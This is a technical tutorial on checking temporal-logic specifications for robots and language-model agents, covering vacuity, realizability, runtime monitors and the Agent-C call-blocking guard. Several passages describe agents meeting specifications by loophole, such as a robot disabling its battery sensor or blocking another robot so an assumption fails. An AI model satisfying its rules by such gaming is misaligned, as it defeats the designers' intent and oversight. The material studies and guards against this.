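A formula is satisfiable if at least one trace satisfies it. GF a ∧ FG c, "keep visiting a and settle at the charger", is unsatisfiable if the robot cannot be at a and the charger at the same time, because it would eventually have to stay at the charger forever and still return to a.

A satisfiability checker has no built-in rule that the robot can be in only one place. Given only GF a ∧ FG c, it returns the trace ({a, c})ω and reports no problem. The designer has to add the facts about the propositions, here G ¬(a ∧ c) and the same rule for every other pair of places. Dokhanchi and colleagues found the same problem with speeds. If separate propositions stand for "above 100" and "above 80", the checker allows traces on which the car is above 100 but not above 80, so it misses faults.

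If the negation is unsatisfiable, every trace satisfies the formula, and an agent can do whatever it likes. One of their survey participants, who had a background in formal logic, produced such a formula for a car that should go above a certain speed and stay there for a while. Without its time limits, and with the charger in place of the speed, the formula is

F(c → G c)

F(c → G c) is true on every trace. If the robot is ever away from the charger, c is false at that moment, so the implication is true there. If the robot is never away from the charger, G c is true at position 0, so the implication is true there. Replacing → with ∧ gives F(c ∧ G c), which is equivalent to the stability formula FG c.

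Most of the other checks are built from these two. To check whether φ implies ψ, a program tests whether φ ∧ ¬ψ is unsatisfiable. This is usually fast for short formulas in plain LTL. The ones that Dokhanchi and colleagues timed took about a twentieth of a second each. Adding time limits to the formulas makes the test harder, and one vacuity check in their timed logic ran for 11 hours.

### Equivalence with a second version

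A second person can translate the same instruction without seeing the first formula, and a program can then check whether the two formulas are equivalent. For the charging rule, suppose the second version is

G((low ∧ ¬a) → (¬a U c)) ∧ G(low → F c)

The first version, G(low → (a U (¬a U c))), implies the second. The converse fails, and the checker returns a trace such as {a, low} ∅ {a} {c} (∅)ω, which the second version accepts but the first rejects. In this run, the warning comes on at a and turns off as the robot leaves, and the robot returns to a before charging. The designer may not have considered a warning that turns off before the robot charges, and now has to decide whether it still counts.

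Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. Two people who both read U as weak until can write equivalent formulas that are both wrong.

### Redundant conjuncts

A conjunct is redundant if the others imply it. In G(low → F c) ∧ GF c, for example, the response formula is redundant because GF c implies it.

Deleting a redundant conjunct can remove the correct part of a formula. In the study of car requirements, one participant had to write a formula requiring that, at each moment of the first 40 seconds, the car's speed exceeds 100 at some time in the following 10 seconds. The participant wrote one conjunct that required exactly this and another that required the speed to be above 100 for the whole 40 seconds. The program correctly reported the first conjunct as redundant, because the second implies it. Deleting the first would have left only the incorrect conjunct.

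### Vacuity

A system satisfies a formula vacuously if some part of the formula could be replaced with anything and the system would still satisfy the result.

Some formulas are vacuous in every system that satisfies them, so a designer can find the fault before any agent exists. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, prove that these are exactly the formulas equivalent to a version of themselves with one part replaced in this way. For the robot, their example becomes

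G(low → F c) ∧ G(¬low → F c)

Neither conjunct implies the other, so the redundancy check flags neither. But together they require a later charge whether or not the warning is on, so the whole formula is equivalent to GF c. Whoever wrote it probably meant the requirement to depend on the warning.

Other formulas are vacuous only in particular systems. A common test makes the formula stricter by replacing one occurrence of a proposition with "true" or "false". The replacement is "false" if the occurrence is under an even number of negations and "true" if it is under an odd number. Since low → F c is short for ¬low ∨ F c, low is under one negation and c is under none. The response formula therefore has two stricter versions, one with low replaced by "true" and one with c replaced by "false".

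| Replacement | Stricter formula | What it means if every run satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| c becomes "false" | G ¬low | The warning never comes on. |
| low becomes "true" | GF c | The robot keeps charging, whatever the warning does. |

The test in the second row can raise a false alarm. In a plant where the warning recurs forever on every run, a robot that answers each warning also satisfies GF c, so the test reports vacuity even though the robot is doing its job. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that people who check real systems don't regard every vacuity as a problem, and may wait a long time for results that don't interest them.

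### Responses met by avoiding the trigger

The first row of that table matters more when an agent chooses its own behaviour. A robot can satisfy G(low → F c) by never letting low become true. It might drive slowly to save power and recharge early, which most designers would welcome. It might also disconnect the battery sensor and later run flat in a corridor. Both traces satisfy the formula because low is never true in either.

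Several repairs are possible, each at a cost.

| Repair | Cost |
|---|---|
| Take low from a meter that the robot cannot reach | Extra hardware |
| Use a trigger that the robot cannot influence, such as a shift bell: G(bell → F c) | The robot charges when its battery is full, and may run flat between bells |
| Add a progress requirement, GF c | The robot must keep charging even if it never needs to |
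| Forbid tampering, for example with G sensor_on | Covers only the kinds of tampering that have a proposition |
| State the purpose of charging: G ¬flat | Needs a reliable proposition for a flat battery |

The progress requirement makes the response formula redundant, so the warning no longer affects what the robot must do. Requiring progress of the trigger is worse, because GF low would force the robot to run its battery down again and again. For the inspection robot, the protected meter is probably the best first repair, because it prevents tampering with the reading and still lets the robot avoid warnings by saving power. A bell would also prevent tampering, but the robot could no longer avoid warnings by saving power.

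Tests of a finished agent need the same care, because a run on which the trigger never occurs is no evidence that the system responds correctly. Dokhanchi and colleagues have their software report every such run. For example, a hundred successful runs without a low-battery warning don't show whether the robot can find its charger.

### Realizability

A formula is satisfiable if at least one trace satisfies it, but the agent does not choose the whole trace. The environment controls the values of some propositions, perhaps including low. A formula is realizable if the agent has a strategy that satisfies it whatever the environment does. The strategy may depend on everything that has happened so far, but not on what the environment will do later.

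For example, G(c ↔ X low) requires the robot to be at the charger exactly when the warning will be on at the next step. Many traces satisfy this formula, but if the environment controls the warning, no strategy can guarantee it, because the robot would have to predict the warning one step ahead.

Early researchers missed the difference between satisfiability and realizability. Pnueli's *Synthesis of Designs* (2006) reports that Wolper and Emerson each considered, around 1981, how to construct a system from a temporal formula, and that both concluded a formula is realizable if and only if it is satisfiable. This is correct when the system controls everything, but *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) points out that the early approach did not treat the environment as an opponent, as it needed to. Realizability is now usually stated as a game. At each step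 the environment picks its propositions and the system responds, and the system wins if the resulting trace satisfies the formula.

Suppose the only route to the charger crosses the hazard zone. The robot starts in a corridor on the other side, next to checkpoint a, and the environment controls the warning.

| Requirements | A strategy that always works |
|---|---|
| G ¬h | Stay in the corridor |
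| G(low → F c) | After any warning, drive through the zone to the charger |
| GF a | Keep returning to a |
| G ¬h ∧ GF a | Keep returning to a without entering the zone |
| G(low → F c) ∧ GF a | The same, but drive through the zone to charge after a warning |
| G ¬h ∧ G(low → F c) | None |
| All three | None |

Each requirement is realizable alone, and so are two of the three pairs. The hazard rule, G ¬h, conflicts with the charging rule, G(low → F c), because the robot can't reach the charger before entering the hazard zone. In LTL, this fact about the route is ¬c W h. Together with G ¬h, it implies G ¬c, so the robot never charges, and the charging rule holds only if the warning never comes on (G ¬low). The combined task is therefore satisfiable, for example by the trace ({a} ∅)ω, but it is unrealizable because the environment can make it fail by switching the warning on once.

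Such a plan for the environment is called a counter-strategy. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) defines it as an environment strategy under which every play violates the specification, whatever the system does. Some tools let the designer explore the counter-strategy by playing the robot while the program plays the environment. In *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, Ehlers and Raman (2014) consider this laborious when there are many propositions, and prefer tools that produce a report in one step. To produce one, a tool might remove one requirement at a time and test whether the rest is realizable, which in this case would single out the hazard rule and the charging rule.

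One compromise is to allow the robot into the zone only during a warning, G(h → low). This also fails if the environment can switch the warning off while the robot is crossing. The designer could allow the crossing until the robot has charged and returned, build another route, or change what the robot can do. Pacheck, James and colleagues (2021) take the last approach in *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks with Learned Abstract Representations*. Their software keeps the task fixed and suggests new skills, or changes to existing ones, that would make the task possible. They demonstrated it on two robots, one that moves blocks and pushes plates and another that handles vials.

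Realizability can be too strict a test for an agent in an MDP. In the example of the gate that opens with probability ½ at each step, F a is unrealizable because an opponent could keep the gate shut forever, yet a robot that waits reaches a with probability 1. In the charger problem, however, the combined task has satisfaction probability 0 if there is a 1 per cent chance of a warning at each step regardless of what the robot does, because a warning then eventually comes with probability 1.

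### Assumptions and the GR(1) fragment

Often a task is unrealizable only because the environment might behave absurdly. Suppose a second robot shares the charger and might occupy it forever. The designer can assume that the charger keeps becoming free, and require a response only on that condition:

GF free → G(low → F c)

This has the general form "assumptions imply guarantees". If the environment meets the assumptions, the system must meet the guarantees.

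Maoz and Ringert, in *GR(1) Synthesis for LTL Specification Patterns*, describe a Lego forklift that must keep delivering cargo and must stop whenever it detects an obstacle. The engineers first assumed that driving forward eventually leads to a station unless the motors stop. But an obstacle stops the motors, so an environment that keeps producing obstacles satisfies the assumption and still prevents any delivery. The engineers then added the assumption that obstacles block the forklift at most twice between stations.

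Checking realizability for full LTL takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula in the worst case. The standard method first translates the formula into an automaton, which may be exponentially larger. It then makes the automaton deterministic, so that each input leads from a given state to only one next state. This step can cause a second exponential increase in size.

GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", is a fragment of LTL that avoids these translations. Its central part has the form

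(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

where each p and q is a condition on a single step. Both sides can also include conditions on the first step and rules that relate one step to the next. Bloem and colleagues show how to solve such a game in O(mnN²) symbolic steps, where N is the number of states and each symbolic step handles a whole set of states at once.

The algorithm works backwards from the guarantees. For each qⱼ, it finds the states from which the system can force qⱼ, or else wait for as long as some pᵢ fails to occur. It keeps only the states from which the system can go on to the next guarantee after meeting this one, and repeats the calculation until the set stops shrinking. The saving is limited because every extra proposition can double N and so quadruple the bound.

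Maoz and Ringert translated 52 of the 55 formulas in Dwyer and colleagues' pattern system into the GR(1) fragment, adding at most three variables to each. For a response formula, a designer can add a variable "due", which is true while a warning has not yet been followed by a charge, and then require GF ¬due. Of the five patterns, only stability cannot be translated this way, because no deterministic automaton of the kind the translation needs can recognise FG g. A task that consists only of a stability formula can still be solved in quadratic time, using an earlier method that Bloem and colleagues cite for games with a single condition of the form G p, F q, GF p or FG q.

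### Winning by breaking the assumption

An agent can satisfy a specification of the form "assumptions imply guarantees" by making the assumptions fail. If the second robot has to leave the charger through a narrow corridor, the inspection robot can park in the corridor. The charger then never becomes free, so the assumption GF free is false and the inspection robot meets its specification without ever charging.

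Existing tools produce such strategies. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots in a small maze. The first must keep visiting two opposite corners, on the assumption that the second keeps visiting the other two, and both have to pass through the middle. The first robot could sensibly wait for the second to pass and then cross. Instead, a tool called slugs produced a strategy in which the first robot waits until the second has left its starting corner, moves into that corner and stays there forever. If the second robot doesn't move at the start, the first blocks the middle.

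GR(1) gives some protection, because its usual rules require the system to keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, show where this stops working. Let r be a request and g a grant, and take the formula

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

The environment must make infinitely many requests but may not repeat one before a grant. The system can prevent a second request by never granting anything, so GF r fails and the implication from assumptions to guarantees is true. The GR(1) rules forbid this because the system misses the deadline for a grant before the environment has broken a safety assumption. If the guarantee is the plain response G(r → F g), there is no deadline, and the system can again satisfy the specification by refusing every grant.

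One remedy is to accept only assumptions that the environment can meet no matter what the system does. A designer can test this by swapping the roles in the realizability check. In the maze, the assumption fails this test because the first robot can always block the second, so the remedy would rule out a reasonable assumption.

Majumdar and colleagues change the requirement on the strategy instead. At every point in a run, the strategy must leave the environment some way to meet its progress assumptions. Parking in the other robot's corner violates this requirement at once. No LTL formula can express it, because it depends on what could still happen, and a trace records only what does happen. Their algorithm enforces the requirement while solving the game, scales as O(N²) in the number of states, like the usual GR(1) method, and finds the sensible strategy for the maze.

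This does not settle what the agent should do when an assumption fails through no fault of the agent. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that must work if fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When too many arrive, the implication is true whatever the system does, so it may stop serving planes altogether. The paper reviews methods for keeping the guarantees as far as possible, acting as well as possible in hopeless positions, or cooperating with the environment, and argues that each falls short in at least one respect. A designer who can do without an assumption should therefore drop it. Ehlers and Raman recommend removing each assumption in turn and checking whether the task is still realizable, since an unnecessary assumption may also indicate a badly written guarantee.

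### Missing requirements

A formula can pass every check and still leave out half the task. In Manna and Pnueli's mutual exclusion example, the only requirement is that two processes are never in their critical sections together. With in₁ and in₂ for "process 1 is inside" and "process 2 is inside", the formula is

G ¬(in₁ ∧ in₂)

The formula is satisfiable, it is not true of every trace, and no part of it is superfluous. It is also easy to realize, because a system in which nobody ever enters satisfies it. A vacuity check on that system would detect the problem. Replacing in₁ with "true" gives G ¬in₂, which the system also satisfies, so in₁ does not affect whether the system satisfies the formula. But this check requires a finished system, and a designer would rather find the gap in the specification earlier.

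The missing requirement is a response for each process, G(try₁ → F in₁) and G(try₂ → F in₂), where tryᵢ means that process i is asking to enter. A progress requirement such as GF in₁ would also exclude the empty system, but it would force process 1 to keep entering forever, even if it had no work to do there. A system can satisfy a response formula by preventing requests, so these two work only if the processes, and not the program that admits them, control try₁ and try₂.

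Manna and Pnueli suggest going through the types of property one by one and asking whether the system needs a requirement of that type and whether the specification already includes it. The five patterns can serve as the list of types. For the patrol robot, the answers might be as follows.

| Pattern | Question | Answer | What the robot may do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | What must never happen? | G ¬h | Take a short cut through the hazard zone |
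| Goal | What must happen at least once? | F a, already implied by the patrol | – |
| Progress | What must keep happening? | GF a ∧ GF b | Stop after one round |
| Response | What must follow what? | G(low → F c) | Ignore the warning |
| Stability | What must hold for good in the end? | Nothing; settling anywhere would end the patrol | – |

Manna and Pnueli call this only a partial remedy. Someone who has written G ¬h can mark safety as covered and never think of a second prohibition, such as one against driving fast near people. That rule would also need new propositions for speed and people.

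## What a finite run can show

All these checks apply to a formula before any agent uses it. Once an agent is running, an observer has to judge it from a prefix, the part of its trace from position 0 to the latest step. Ordinary LTL assigns truth values only to infinite traces, so a prefix settles a formula only if the formula has the same truth value on every continuation. A prefix is hopeless if no continuation satisfies the formula. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use the more common term "bad prefix" and define a safety formula as one where every violating trace has a bad prefix.

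The table gives one observed prefix of the inspection robot's trace for each pattern.

| Pattern | Observed so far | A continuation that satisfies it | A continuation that violates it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, G ¬h | ∅ {a} {h} | None | Any | Violated |
| Goal, F a | ∅ {b} {a} | Any | None | Satisfied |
| Progress, GF a | {a} ∅ {b} {a} | (∅ {a})ω | (∅)ω | Undecided |
| Response, G(low → F c) | ∅ {low} {low, c} | (∅)ω | ({low})ω | Undecided |
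| Stability, FG c | {a} ∅ {c} {c} | ({c})ω | (∅)ω | Undecided |

An observer of a finite run can refute G ¬h but never confirm it, because the robot may still enter the hazard zone at a later step. The observer can confirm F a but never refute it, since a robot that has not yet reached a may still do so. For the other three patterns, a finite run can do neither, because every prefix has some continuations that satisfy the formula and others that violate it. Adding a deadline to a response task makes it possible to refute. If the robot must charge within three steps of every warning, four steps without a charge, starting with the warning, prove a violation.

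"All its continuations" includes ones that the agent cannot produce. If the robot's motor burns out in a corridor, F a stays undecided, although in practice the task has failed. An observer with a model of the plant can exclude the impossible continuations and so decide more cases.

Repeated runs can also provide statistical evidence. If the robot entered the hazard zone on 1 per cent of its shifts, independently, the chance of 300 clean shifts in a row would be about 5 per cent. Observing 300 clean shifts therefore makes a rate of 1 per cent or more unlikely under the same conditions, but it does not confirm G ¬h.

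### Good prefixes and the hierarchy

Manna and Pnueli explain these differences by classifying properties, which are sets of infinite traces. They choose a set of finite sequences, called "good" prefixes, and ask how many prefixes of a trace are good.

| Class | A trace belongs if | Robot's formula | A prefix is good if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | All its prefixes are good | G ¬h | It ends outside the hazard zone |
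| Guarantee | At least one is good | F a | It ends at a |
| Recurrence | Infinitely many are good | GF a | It ends at a |
| Recurrence | Infinitely many are good | G(low → F c) | No warning is still waiting for a charge |
| Persistence | All but finitely many are good | FG c | It ends at the charger |

An observer can see a trace violate a safety formula, since one prefix that is not good is enough, but cannot see the trace satisfy it, since all of its infinitely many prefixes must be good. A guarantee formula needs only one good prefix, so an observer can see it satisfied but not violated. For recurrence and persistence formulas, an observer can see neither, because both depend on the prefixes still to come. Even if the first million prefixes are all good, every later one could fail to be good, and the reverse is also possible.

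The classes overlap because we can choose any set of finite prefixes as the good ones. G ¬h is also a recurrence formula, because we can count a prefix as good only when the robot has stayed out of the hazard zone at every step so far. After one visit to the zone, no later prefix is good, so infinitely many prefixes are good only if all are. F a is also a recurrence formula, because we can count a prefix as good once it contains a visit to a. The same choices make both formulas persistence formulas. What an observer can decide from a finite run therefore depends on the smallest class that contains the formula.

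Manna and Pnueli also give a test for safety. A formula is a safety formula exactly when every trace without a hopeless prefix satisfies it. GF a fails this test because the trace (∅)ω, where a never holds, violates GF a but has no hopeless prefix. After any finite prefix, the robot can still start returning to a.

A distance between traces also shows the difference. If two traces first differ at position j, Manna and Pnueli set their distance at 2⁻ʲ. Safety properties are then the closed sets, which contain the limits of their convergent sequences, and guarantee properties are the open sets. For example, if a series of robots reach a at step 1, step 2, step 3 and so on, their traces all satisfy F a, but they approach the trace of a robot that never reaches a, which does not satisfy F a.

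### Combinations of classes

In each of the four classes, combining two formulas with "and" or "or" gives another formula in that class. For the "and" of two safety formulas, a prefix can count as good when it is good for both. The same rule fails for recurrence, because GF a ∧ GF b requires infinitely many visits to each checkpoint, but no prefix ends at both. Manna and Pnueli instead count a prefix as good when the robot is at b for the first time since it was last at a. There are infinitely many such prefixes exactly when the robot visits both checkpoints infinitely often.

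The complete patrol task from the earlier example combines an until, an order rule, a progress formula, a safety formula and a response. Each belongs to the recurrence class, some because they are safety or guarantee formulas, so the whole task does too.

Boolean combinations of safety and guarantee formulas form a larger class called obligation. One example is F low → F c, "if there is ever a warning, the robot charges at some time", which is equivalent to G ¬low ∨ F c. Another is the common task "reach a and never enter h", F a ∧ G ¬h. A formula is an obligation exactly when it is both a recurrence and a persistence formula.

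Combinations of recurrence and persistence formulas form the reactivity class. For example, GF low → GF c is equivalent to FG ¬low ∨ GF c, which requires charging infinitely often only if warnings occur infinitely often. According to Spot's manual, this class contains every property that a standard automaton on infinite traces can recognise, including every property expressible in LTL.

### Splitting a property into safety and liveness

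Lamport's informal idea of liveness is that something must happen. Formally, a property is a liveness property if every finite prefix can be extended to a run that satisfies it. The goal, progress, response and stability patterns are all liveness properties for the robot's propositions, so an observer can never detect a violation of any of them in finite time.

Many useful formulas are neither safety nor liveness. ¬h U a, for instance, has hopeless prefixes, such as ∅ {h}, but the trace (∅)ω violates it without having one. Manna and Pnueli prove that every property is nevertheless the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let P be the set of traces that satisfy a formula, and define two larger sets:

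- S contains the traces that have no hopeless prefix for P.
- L contains the traces in P, together with all traces that have a hopeless prefix for P.

S is a safety property, because any trace outside S has a hopeless prefix, and every continuation of that prefix is also outside S. L is a liveness property, because every prefix has a continuation in L. If a prefix has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, the prefix is hopeless and all its continuations are in L.

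The intersection of S and L is P. Every trace in P belongs to both sets. A trace in S has no hopeless prefix, so it can be in L only if it is in P.

For ¬h U a, S corresponds to ¬h W a, "no hazard before a". L corresponds to F(a ∨ h), because L also contains the traces on which the robot enters the hazard zone before a. Manna and Pnueli use a simpler liveness part for formulas of this kind, here F a. Both liveness parts have the same intersection with ¬h W a, so the split is not unique.

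Someone watching the robot can detect a violation of the safety part, ¬h W a, as soon as it happens, but can never prove that the liveness part, F a, has failed. To guarantee either part on every run, a designer needs a proof about the system. Manna and Pnueli note that the two parts call for different proofs. For safety, the designer shows that a condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. For liveness, the designer finds a quantity that measures the distance to the desired event and shows that it keeps falling until the event happens.

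### The hierarchy applied to 55 templates

Spot can find the smallest class of a formula automatically. Its manual applies the program to the 55 LTL formulas in Dwyer and colleagues' pattern system:

| Smallest class | Formulas |
|---|---|
| Safety | 37 |
| Recurrence | 12 |
| Obligation | 2 |
| Reactivity | 2 |
| Guarantee | 1 |
| Persistence | 1 |

For two-thirds of the templates, an observer can therefore detect every violation in finite time. The share of real requirements with this property may differ, because the count gives each template equal weight. In Dwyer and colleagues' survey, plain response, a recurrence formula, was by far the most common template.

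The only persistence formula covers precedence after an event. With the robot's propositions, it is

G ¬a ∨ F(a ∧ (¬c W low))

The formula is meant to express "after the first visit to a, no charge before a warning". A breach of this rule is visible as soon as it happens, so the formula should be a safety formula. It isn't one, because the F lets any visit to a count, not only the first. On {a} {c} {a} {low} (∅)ω, the robot charges without a warning after its first visit to a, but the second visit still makes the formula true. The formula ¬a W (a ∧ (¬c W low)) starts at the first visit and is a safety formula. An unexpected class can be a sign of a mistake in the formula.

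Spot classifies formulas by their meaning rather than by their operators. For example, F a ∨ (¬a W a) contains an "eventually", but every trace satisfies it, so Spot puts it in the safety class. The manual's other exceptions to the recurrence class are two long formulas for chains of responses inside an interval that may never close.

### Monitors with three verdicts

A monitor is a program that reads the trace as the agent runs and reports a verdict after each step. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use three verdicts, following earlier work by Bauer and colleagues:

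- Satisfied: every continuation of the prefix satisfies the formula.
- Violated: every continuation violates it.
- Undecided: some continuations satisfy it and others violate it.

Their monitor works by progression. After each step, it rewrites the formula to describe what the rest of the trace must do. G φ becomes "whatever φ still requires, and G φ". φ U ψ becomes "either whatever ψ still requires, or both whatever φ still requires and φ U ψ". A basic proposition becomes true or false straight away.

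| Step | What remains of G(low → F c) | What remains of ¬h U a |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | G(low → F c) | ¬h U a |
| {low} | F c ∧ G(low → F c) | ¬h U a |
| {b} | F c ∧ G(low → F c) | ¬h U a |
| {c} | G(low → F c) | ¬h U a |
| {h} | G(low → F c) | False |

The monitor reports a violation when the remaining formula is "false" and success when it is "true". Alamdari and colleagues prove that these two verdicts are always correct if the labels are correct. The response formula never reaches either verdict, but the remaining formula shows whether the robot still has to recharge.

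Progression can miss a violation. For example, no trace satisfies F a ∧ G ¬a, so the correct verdict is "violated" from the start. But as long as the robot stays away from a, progression returns the same formula after each step, so the monitor reports "undecided". A satisfiability check beforehand would find this contradiction, though others may appear only after some steps.

Bauer and Haslum warn in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* (2010) that progression can make the remaining formula grow exponentially with the length of the run. An automaton built in advance can also be very large, but the time it takes per step does not depend on the length of the run. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression because people can read the remaining formula and add new rules during a run.

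Some formulas leave even a perfect monitor undecided for ever:

| Formula | Can the verdict be "satisfied"? | Can it be "violated"? | Traces that stay undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬h | No | Yes | All that satisfy the formula |
| F a | Yes | No | All that violate it |
| ¬h U a | Yes | Yes | Those that never reach a or h |
| The complete patrol task | No | Yes | Those that never enter h or visit b out of turn |
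| GF a, G(low → F c), FG c | No | No | All |

The patrol task's row shows that a monitor can report no violation even when the robot fails its task. For example, the robot could park in a corridor on its first day, ignore every warning and never move again.

Bauer and Haslum describe a four-verdict refinement that divides "undecided" into "possibly true" and "possibly false", depending on whether the formula would hold if the run ended at the current step. For the response formula, the verdict is "possibly false" whenever a warning is still unanswered, which is useful to an operator. For GF a, the verdict is "possibly true" only while the robot is at a, so it keeps changing even if the robot patrols perfectly.

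### Tasks that end

Many tasks have an end, such as a delivery, a shift or a conversation with a customer. LTLf has the same syntax as LTL, but its traces are finite. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), De Giacomo and Vardi show that LTLf can express less than it first appears to, and propose a richer logic with similar computational complexity.

Let n be the last position of the trace. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the usual definitions. The clauses for propositions, "not" and "and" stay the same, and two clauses change:

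- X φ is true at position i exactly when i < n and φ is true at i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at position i exactly when ψ is true at some j with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including j.

F φ now means that φ holds at some position from i to n, and G φ means that it holds at all of them. At the last position, X φ is false for every φ, because there is no next step. Weak next, defined as ¬X ¬φ, is true at the last position and agrees with X everywhere else.

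With these definitions, GF g and FG g both mean that g holds at the last step. The proof for GF g is short:

1. Suppose GF g is true. Then F g is true at every position, including n. No position comes after n, so g holds at n.
2. Suppose g holds at n. From any position i, the position n is still to come or is i itself, so F g is true at i. As i could be any position, GF g is true.

FG g works in much the same way:

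1. Suppose FG g is true. Then there is a position i such that g holds at every position from i to n, so g holds at n.
2. Suppose g holds at n. Then G g is true at n, because n is the only position left. So FG g is true.

Neither pattern therefore expresses what it was meant to. A robot that visits a only once, at the last step of its shift, satisfies GF a. A pendulum that happens to be upright when the run ends satisfies the stability formula for the swing-up task. The two-checkpoint patrol, GF a ∧ GF b, becomes impossible because the robot would have to be at both checkpoints at the last step. For a shift that ends, the designer has to specify a number of rounds or a maximum gap between visits.

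Response keeps more of its meaning on a finite trace. G(low → F c) is true exactly when every warning is followed by a charge, at the same step or later. A finite run that ends ∅ {low} ∅ therefore violates the formula, whereas someone who had observed only those steps of an infinite run couldn't yet tell, because a charge might still come.

This can be unfair to the robot if a warning comes at the last step, when it has no time to reach the charger. The formula G((low ∧ XXX ⊤) → F c) does not apply to warnings in the last three steps, because XXX ⊤ is true only if at least three more steps follow. A different problem arises if the robot decides when the run ends, because it could charge once and then end its shift before another warning comes.

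Finite traces can also make a reasonable-looking rule impossible to follow as intended. Suppose two lights x and y must alternate, as in G(x → X y) ∧ G(y → X x). Once either light comes on, every step requires another, so no finite trace in which a light comes on can satisfy the formula. It is therefore equivalent to G(¬x ∧ ¬y), which keeps both lights off. Replacing X with weak next solves the problem.

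### Repeating the last state

Software that plans a sequence of actions in advance often treats a finite run as infinite by repeating the last state for ever. Bauer and Haslum consider this reasonable for classical planning, which assumes that only the plan's actions change the world.

Repetition and LTLf provably agree on all formulas without X or weak next. So under repetition, as in LTLf, GF g and FG g each hold exactly when g holds at the last step. Repetition and LTLf can differ on formulas with X. The table shows the results of judging the finite run ∅ {a} {low} {c} in three ways.

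| Formula | Three verdicts | LTLf | Last state repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬h | Undecided | True | True |
| F a | Satisfied | True | True |
| GF a | Undecided | False | False |
| FG c | Undecided | True | True |
| G(low → F c) | Undecided | True | True |
| G(c → X c) | Undecided | False | True |

The last formula requires the robot to stay at the charger once it arrives. Under LTLf the formula fails, because the last step has no next step at which the robot could still be there. If the last state instead repeats forever, the robot stays at the charger.

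Repetition has the advantage of preserving the equivalences of ordinary LTL, because the repeated traces are ordinary infinite traces. For example, ¬X φ can still be replaced with X ¬φ. In LTLf this replacement fails because, at the last position, ¬X φ is true and X ¬φ is false.

Some formulas also become equivalent, such as FG(a ∨ b) and FG a ∨ FG b. They differ only when a robot moves back and forth between the two checkpoints forever, which cannot happen when the last state repeats.

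Bauer and Haslum mention the stricter option of accepting a plan only if the three-valued verdict is "satisfied". This guarantees success whatever happens after the plan ends. But it would reject every plan for a task that includes G ¬h, because no finite plan can rule out a later visit to the hazard zone. For a task that ends, LTLf is usually the better choice, provided the designer checks each use of X and does not rely on GF or FG.

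Software also needs a way to tell whether a trace has ended or was cut off. Ansarifard and colleagues require an end marker and count any trace without one as a failure. If a recording stops just after the robot reaches a, it therefore fails F a, even though no continuation could undo the visit.

### Temporal rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by making tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. The sequence of these calls is the agent's trace, which usually ends when the agent gives its final answer. Several recent papers state rules about such sequences as temporal formulas.

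Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a system that blocks calls that would break a rule. Its rules can refer to the arguments of a call, so they can require that the file an agent closes is the one it opened. Leaving those details aside, its five basic predicates correspond to familiar formulas:

| Predicate | Example | Corresponding formula | Pattern |
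|---|---|---|---|
| Forall | Never delete the root folder | G ¬delete_root | Safety |
| Exists | Create a certain resource | F create | Goal |
| Before | Open a file before reading it | ¬read W open | Precedence |
| After | Close a file after opening it | G(open → XF close) | Response |
| Seq | Use a resource, then dispose of it | F(use ∧ XF dispose) | Nested goals |

Before each call, Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and uses a logic solver to check whether any finite continuation still satisfies the rules. If none does, the model has to produce a different call. This prevents breaches of "forall" and "before" rules, such as reading a customer's order before verifying the customer's identity. Agent-C cannot force the agent to make a call that a rule still requires. If the agent tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C records that the session ended in error. The guarantee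 of full compliance covers only sessions that end without this error.

The researchers tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which a second language model plays a customer. They checked each finished trace for breaches of the company's policies. Conformance is the share of tasks with no breach. Utility is the share in which the agent also completed the customer's task.

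| Model and tasks | Conformance, model alone | Utility, model alone | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

With Agent-C, conformance was 100 per cent in every case. In 34 further tasks, the customer tried to make the agent break a policy. On the retail half, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone conformed in 23.5 per cent of tasks and completed the harmful request in 29.4 per cent. With Agent-C, it conformed in all of them and completed no harmful requests.

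We would expect a system designed to block every breach to score 100 per cent. The utility figures are more informative, because a strict guard could easily have stopped agents from finishing their work. Part of the gain in utility comes from its definition, which excludes tasks completed with a breach. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C took 480 seconds per ordinary task, compared with 333 seconds for the model alone.

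### Scoring a sequence of calls

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, measure compliance on a scale instead of with a single verdict. Their language has all the LTL operators, read over finite traces, and one of their examples is the response formula G(search → F cite), "every search must lead to a citation". Each rule κᵢ has a weight wᵢ. If V is the set of rules that the trace violates, the compliance score is

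C = 1 − (Σ of wᵢ over the rules in V) / (Σ of wᵢ over all rules)

An agent scores 0.9 if the rules it breaks carry a tenth of the total weight. This score allows finer comparisons than a single formula for the whole task, but a high score can hide a serious breach unless the designer gave the broken rule enough weight.

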